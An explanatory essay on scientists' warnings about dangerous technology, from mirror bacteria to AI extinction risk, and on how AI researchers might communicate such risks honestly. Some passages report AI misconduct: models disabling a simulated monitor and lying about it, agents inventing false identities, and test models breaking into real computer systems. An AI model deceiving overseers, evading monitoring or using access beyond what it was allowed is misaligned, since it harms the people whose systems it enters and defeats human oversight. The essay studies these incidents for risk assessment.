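Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. Some biologists wanted to create a bacterium with all of these molecules reversed, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules resist decay, which could make them useful as drugs.

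In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that most of them had at first doubted that such bacteria could pose a major risk. Several had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose founder was one of the 38.

They warned that immune systems might not respond properly to mirror bacteria, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, which would be reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might not eat them. Some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and mirror versions could do the same. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through the environment and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including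 people.

Experiments support parts of this argument. Animals, for example, do not reliably make antibodies against mirror proteins. No one can test the whole argument, because mirror bacteria don't exist. Adamala and colleagues thought creating them was probably at least a decade away. They proposed forbidding research that aims to create mirror bacteria and asked funders to say they would not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, but did not want new limits on making individual mirror molecules for medicine.

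An article in Think Global Health reports that researchers, funders and policymakers soon signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium in 2025. Since then, the debate has mostly been about which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biologist whose laboratory makes mirror-image proteins, has objected to broad restrictions on research into such molecules.

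It is too early to call this a success. It was easy for the scientists to promise not to create mirror bacteria, because nobody will be able to create them for ten years and chemists can make mirror drugs without them. The article in Think Global Health also argues that self-restraint is not enough without lasting policy. But the scientists have at least shown that people will publicly give up a goal of their own when colleagues can explain how it might end in disaster.

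### What the four cases support

In these cases, scientists' standing did not depend much on whether they were right. Berg's group raised a false alarm and kept its reputation. The Franck committee correctly predicted an arms race and was ignored on the question it cared about most. Drexler lost his standing among chemists before anybody knew whether assemblers could work. Berg was a leading figure in the field he was warning about, and he and his peers decided together what to do. Drexler had a doctorate from MIT, but according to Jones he never joined any of the scientific communities whose work he wrote about.

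The three older warnings did not cut off funding either. Funding for genetic engineering, physics and nanotechnology grew because governments and investors wanted the products. This matches what has happened in AI since 2023. The growth doesn't rule out that warnings can reduce funding, because funding for all three fields might have grown even faster without them.

Small requests did better than large ones. Berg asked colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment, and they did. The mirror life group asked people not to create one kind of organism, and so far nobody has. Szilard's colleagues needed rival governments to give up control of a weapon, and Joy wanted researchers to abandon whole lines of work. Neither happened. But the scientists who made small requests could also carry out much of the work themselves, so four cases can't show whether that mattered more than the size of the request.

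People also remember these cases because they make good stories, and we might draw different lessons from other cases. In January 2012, for example, researchers who were making bird flu spread more easily between mammals agreed to pause their work. They resumed a year later, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone should do such experiments. The most common cases may be those in which everyone ignored the warning and the danger never appeared, but they are also the hardest to find.

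The conditions under which scientists gave the warnings are at least easier to compare.

| Warning | Did the scientists have money at stake? | Could they stop the work themselves? | Could they say how the harm would happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Little at the time | Mostly | Yes, but with few data |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | No | No | Yes |
| Nanotechnology, 1986 and 2000 | Little | No | Yes, but only with machines that nobody could build |
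| Mirror life, 2024 | Little | Mostly, for now | Yes, with some experimental evidence |
| AI, 2023 to 2026 | Many do | No, except by agreement between companies | Partly |

The biologists had more of a financial stake than the table suggests. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, less than four months after their inventors, Boyer and Stanley Cohen, signed the letter. But a pause still delayed their own research, whereas Hubinger's warning did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Joy wrote in 2000 that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers" of new technology. Many people now say that AI companies do profit from publicizing the dangers of theirs. Coxon and Bengio are much closer to Berg's position than Hubinger or Amodei are.

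The biggest difference from 1974 is that AI researchers cannot stop the work. In 1974, relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on government grants, and NIH could withdraw funding from those that broke its rules. AI companies pay for their own research and compete with one another, and they soon replace researchers who resign. Joy also pointed out that governments had developed the dangerous technologies of the 20th century, while companies were developing the new ones. The physicists' attempt to agree on secrecy in 1939 may therefore be a better guide to AI than Asilomar, because one team's refusal was enough to defeat it.

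A useful agreement on AI would not need many signatures, because only a few companies can build the most powerful models. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all supported a slowdown by the autumn of 2026. However, Chinese developers are only months behind, and AI companies would lose far more from a pause than the biologists lost by waiting seven months.

AI researchers can describe a concrete mechanism for some dangers but not others. They can explain in detail how a model might help someone attack a computer network, and AISI has published a record of agents deceiving a stranger. They cannot yet trace the steps from either of these to extinction as precisely as the mirror life group traced the spread of a bacterium. An AI warning modelled on the 1974 letter would have to name a particular experiment, such as letting a new model train its successor without human checks, and ask developers to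 postpone it until they had tested whether a specific fear was justified.

Anyone requesting such a pause would also need a way to tell when it could safely end. The biologists could study weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, and within a few years they had learned enough to relax the rules. AI developers can test today's models in closed environments, but the results may not apply to a much more capable system, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Evidence that a pause in AI can safely end could therefore be much harder to get than it was for the 1974 pause.

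## What courses lie between endorsing and dismissing?

In 1974, biologists named a particular experiment to postpone. AI researchers who can't do the same can still do more than endorse or dismiss warnings of existential risk. The five courses described here are ways of speaking and acting in public, so they don't require a moderate estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and someone who puts it at 0.1% could follow any of them, and people who disagree almost that much have already worked together on some.

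### Reporting the evidence without recommending a policy

The scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park is now in its second edition, again with Bengio as chair. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how people might manage them, but recommends no policies. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Russell but also Narayanan and Dietterich, and Kapoor was one of the writers.

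The assessment is meant to help governments weigh the risk of acting too early on weak evidence against the risk of waiting too long for proof, which the team calls the "evidence dilemma".

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that some experts think this could lead to "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Others find such outcomes implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues give no probability and don't estimate how many experts hold each view.

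It traces the disagreement to three questions: whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to use that ability, and whether people will deploy them in places where they could. A sceptic and a worried researcher can use these questions to find out where they disagree.

The team then reports the evidence on each question. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models turned off a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers. The team concludes that the AI systems of early 2026 posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

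A researcher who follows this course describes such experiments, says what they fail to show, and declines to tell governments whether to ban anything. Critics can fairly object that officials need advice and that careful summaries go out of date. Five months after this summary appeared, an agent in AISI's tests was inventing false identities to get its code into a real project. Shorter, more frequent updates would reduce the delay. Policy advice also depends on values and politics, on which AI researchers have no special authority. Researchers who want to recommend a policy can do so elsewhere, as Bengio did when he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

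A team that stays neutral on policy still has to choose which risks deserve attention. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues expect a United Nations panel to cover the broader subjects. People who think warnings about extinction distract from present harms could reasonably cite this change as an example.

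### Joining present and extreme risks

Work on present harms and work on extinction risk compete less if today's AI makes later catastrophes more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that it could. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to invent worse ones.

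AI could have a similar effect even if it never surpasses the systems developers already know how to build. Governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may skip safety precautions and cooperate less on other dangers. Large technology companies can also make themselves hard to regulate. In 2021, when Australia proposed that platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

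The added risk could be considerable. Suppose nuclear war has a 2% chance of permanently ending civilisation this century, and rivalry over AI raises that chance by a quarter, to 2.5%. AI would have added half a percentage point of existential risk even if no system escaped human control.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken economies and institutions until a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

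Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust what they see and hear, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI system in the story could have ended civilisation alone.

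Someone taking this course might say that deepfakes matter because they hurt people now and would make a future crisis harder to manage. That person would study how harms interact, and ask regulators in different industries to share data, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, since watching for slow damage would do little to stop a sudden takeover.

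But civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but not that recovery might be impossible, and connected countries can also help one another. The claim that a collapse would be permanent is therefore about as speculative as the claim that a deceptive agent would cause extinction. Many of the policies don't depend on the collapse being permanent, because a power grid that can survive a cyberattack is worth having even if the collapse would have been temporary.

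Narayanan and Kapoor also want more attention to slow, widespread harms. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that these harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential. They also think Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism".

### Arguing from recorded incidents

Coxon said the break-in at Hugging Face was one reason he spoke out. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports how computer security specialists saw such incidents. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He would not predict the future, and he admitted that aligning AI looks much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger is that agents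 get into systems they should not touch, he thinks better security may be a more attainable place to start.

A researcher who argues this way describes what the agent did, what it could reach, what permissions it had and how long people took to stop it. The remedies are ordinary ones, such as isolating test machines from the internet, giving agents only the permissions they need, and watching them while they work. This approach gives regulators something specific to act on, which the Fortune columnist thought Coxon had failed to provide.

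But people developed these practices against human attackers, who can't work around the clock. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that if 10,000 agents work out how to cooperate, they "will figure out a way". Precautions that would have stopped every incident so far might not stop a much more capable system, which is what Coxon fears.

Without endorsing or dismissing the warnings, researchers can partly test them by measuring the abilities an AI system would need to escape control permanently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several that people have begun to test, including the ability to copy itself and to resist shutdown. If each new generation of models resisted shutdown more often, that would be evidence about where AI is heading, but it would not show that AI will cause extinction.

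Incidents can also be hard to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company at first attributed this more to its operations than to the models' alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Disconnecting the test machines would fix the first problem, but the second requires developers to change the models. A useful incident report therefore has to cover the model's behaviour as well as the operational mistake.

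### Backing measures that help either way

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an early reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement, called for institutions that would reduce existing risks and prepare people for new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed a similar idea into a detailed policy.

Governments may not be able to compromise between the two sides, because some protections against one danger make another worse. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Letting anyone download the models would spread that power, but might release a system that nobody could control.

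Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for "no regret" measures, which would help no matter which side is right. Governments could protect the free press, hire more technical experts, fund research on AI's risks and build early warning systems. They could also require companies to report harmful incidents, and give legal protection to whistleblowers and independent researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat open model releases separately, favouring them for now but wanting governments to be ready to change course.

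Their opponents accept a good deal of this. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Without anyone having to change their mind about extinction, the group agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They also wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

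A researcher can support such laws without first persuading anyone about p(doom). But if the worst fears are right, the laws may be much too weak, because an incident report would be little use against an extremely capable AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by members of the *AI 2027* team, says that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that today's judgments about what it can't do will no longer matter.

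However, audits and whistleblowers might reveal the start of such self-improvement early enough for people to respond. People who support these measures can also ask for stricter rules. Even *AI is not normal technology*, which rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise, says their policy conclusions may be correct.

Agreement has not made these measures easy to pass. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan admit they have yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research. They think one reason is that resilience requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. At the state level, California now requires incident reports and Illinois will require audits.

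### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical article in Noema, asks what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to stop being purely hypothetical. Everyone in the dispute could usefully answer a version of that question before the evidence arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor think evidence could settle part of the dispute. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the same sense, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They argue that a 10% estimate for nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events nobody can foresee. But an AI catastrophe also depends on unforeseeable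 choices, such as how much power people give to AI systems, so research may never settle the matter as neatly as measurements did for YR4.

It is also surprisingly hard to find evidence that would favour one side. Both camps agreed in the joint statement that AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Neither result should therefore make anyone switch sides.

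Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if developers build and deploy AI within ten years that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, then their view of AI as a normal technology "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for such AI, so each will look less credible if it still doesn't exist well after his date.

In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat two narrower predictions. They expect AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting is easy to score, but they don't say how large a lead would be meaningful. In Metaculus's comparison for the summer of 2026, the best bots drew level with a team of professional forecasters. That makes the omission more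 important, because both sides could claim to have been right if AI takes a narrow lead.

A good promise to change one's mind names something that could happen well before a disaster and says what the speaker would do in response. Otherwise, the speaker can find excuses not to change, or choose evidence that would arrive only after a disaster. A sceptic could promise to support licensing if, before 2029, an AI agent copies itself to outside computers and keeps running for a week while its developer tries to stop it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could promise to halve that estimate if researchers learn to examine a model before its release and predict nearly all the misbehaviour that users later find. Neither event would prove anything about extinction, but the public could check whether the speaker had kept the promise.

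### Whether moderation misleads

Coxon's complaint that senior people soften their public language applies to some of these courses. Researchers who argue from incidents or back no-regret laws could go years without mentioning extinction. They have a good reason to leave it out, since people say messages about jobs would move them more.

If a researcher privately puts the risk at 30% but tells a legislator only that incident reporting would be sensible, the legislator will probably conclude that the danger is modest, even though the researcher has said nothing false. The joint statement avoids this problem because the people who wrote it say openly that they "wildly" disagree about the long run. Bengio avoids it too, because his fears are well known and the report he chairs carries a notice that it may not represent his views. Dinaburg's refusal to predict the future misleads nobody if he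 really has no prediction. Researchers can campaign for whatever they think will pass, as long as they state their own estimate somewhere public and answer honestly when people ask.

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that even neutral discussion makes speculation look respectable. The Noema essay favours discussing real problems over steering the public towards hypothetical ones. Ball's essay in Prospect calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. If he is right, reporting that experts disagree about it could make the industry's marketing look like one side of a scientific debate.

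This is a fair criticism of how Bengio and colleagues describe the disagreement, because readers can't tell whether the worried experts are half the field or one in a hundred. Survey results would have shown that the worry is not confined to a fringe. The team partly makes up for this by listing the abilities an AI system would need and explaining that current systems fell short. Leaving extinction out would also have been a judgment, and a hard one to defend when so many researchers give it at least a 5% chance.

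Kasirzadeh's story is more vulnerable to the sceptics' complaint. Each new detail makes the story more vivid but less likely, because the blackout, the crash, the riots and the wars all have to happen. Kasirzadeh presents it as a thought experiment, not a forecast, but readers who remember the wars may well forget that.

Researchers can say how good the evidence is each time the subject of extinction comes up. This reduces the risk of hiding a real fear by mentioning extinction too rarely, or of making a guess sound like knowledge by mentioning it too often.

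### A warning rewritten

"AI could kill us all" leaves out nearly everything a listener needs in order to judge it. "Could" covers any probability from one in a billion to near certainty, and "AI" might mean today's chatbots or something nobody has built. Suppose the speaker is a safety researcher at an AI company who owns some of its shares and agrees with Hubinger's estimate. A fuller version might read:

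> I think there is more than a 10% chance that future AI systems will kill everyone within the next ten years. Companies are trying to build AI that improves itself, and nobody knows how to make sure it would do what people want. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. That shows developers can lose control of a test, but not that AI could kill everyone, and I can't describe every step from one to the other. My estimate is a personal judgement, and some researchers I respect put the risk below 1%. I also work for an AI company and own shares in it. The shares may rise if people think our technology is powerful, and fall if governments restrict it.

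The claim now has a probability and a period, so people can hold the speaker to it. It also concerns one particular danger, that people lose control of AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes this as one of two broad routes to catastrophe. The other is that people use AI as a weapon.

The basis for the claim is the hardest part to write. Anyone who tries to explain how a break-in during a test could lead to human extinction will soon notice which steps are missing. Some speakers may then lower their estimate. Others may keep it because they think a superintelligence would find a route they can't foresee, but they should then cite that reason instead of the break-in.

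A speaker who gives a probability of extinction loses little by admitting that it is a judgement, since Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Admitting to owning shares in an AI company is more awkward, but journalists would probably find out anyway. A sceptic who calls extinction by AI science fiction should meet the same standard. LeCun, for instance, would give his reasons for putting the risk below 0.01% and mention his own company.

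Few people would share a paragraph with this many qualifications, but its essential parts fit into two sentences: "I think there's more than a one-in-ten chance that future AI kills everyone within ten years. That's my judgement, not a measurement, and I own shares in a company that builds AI."
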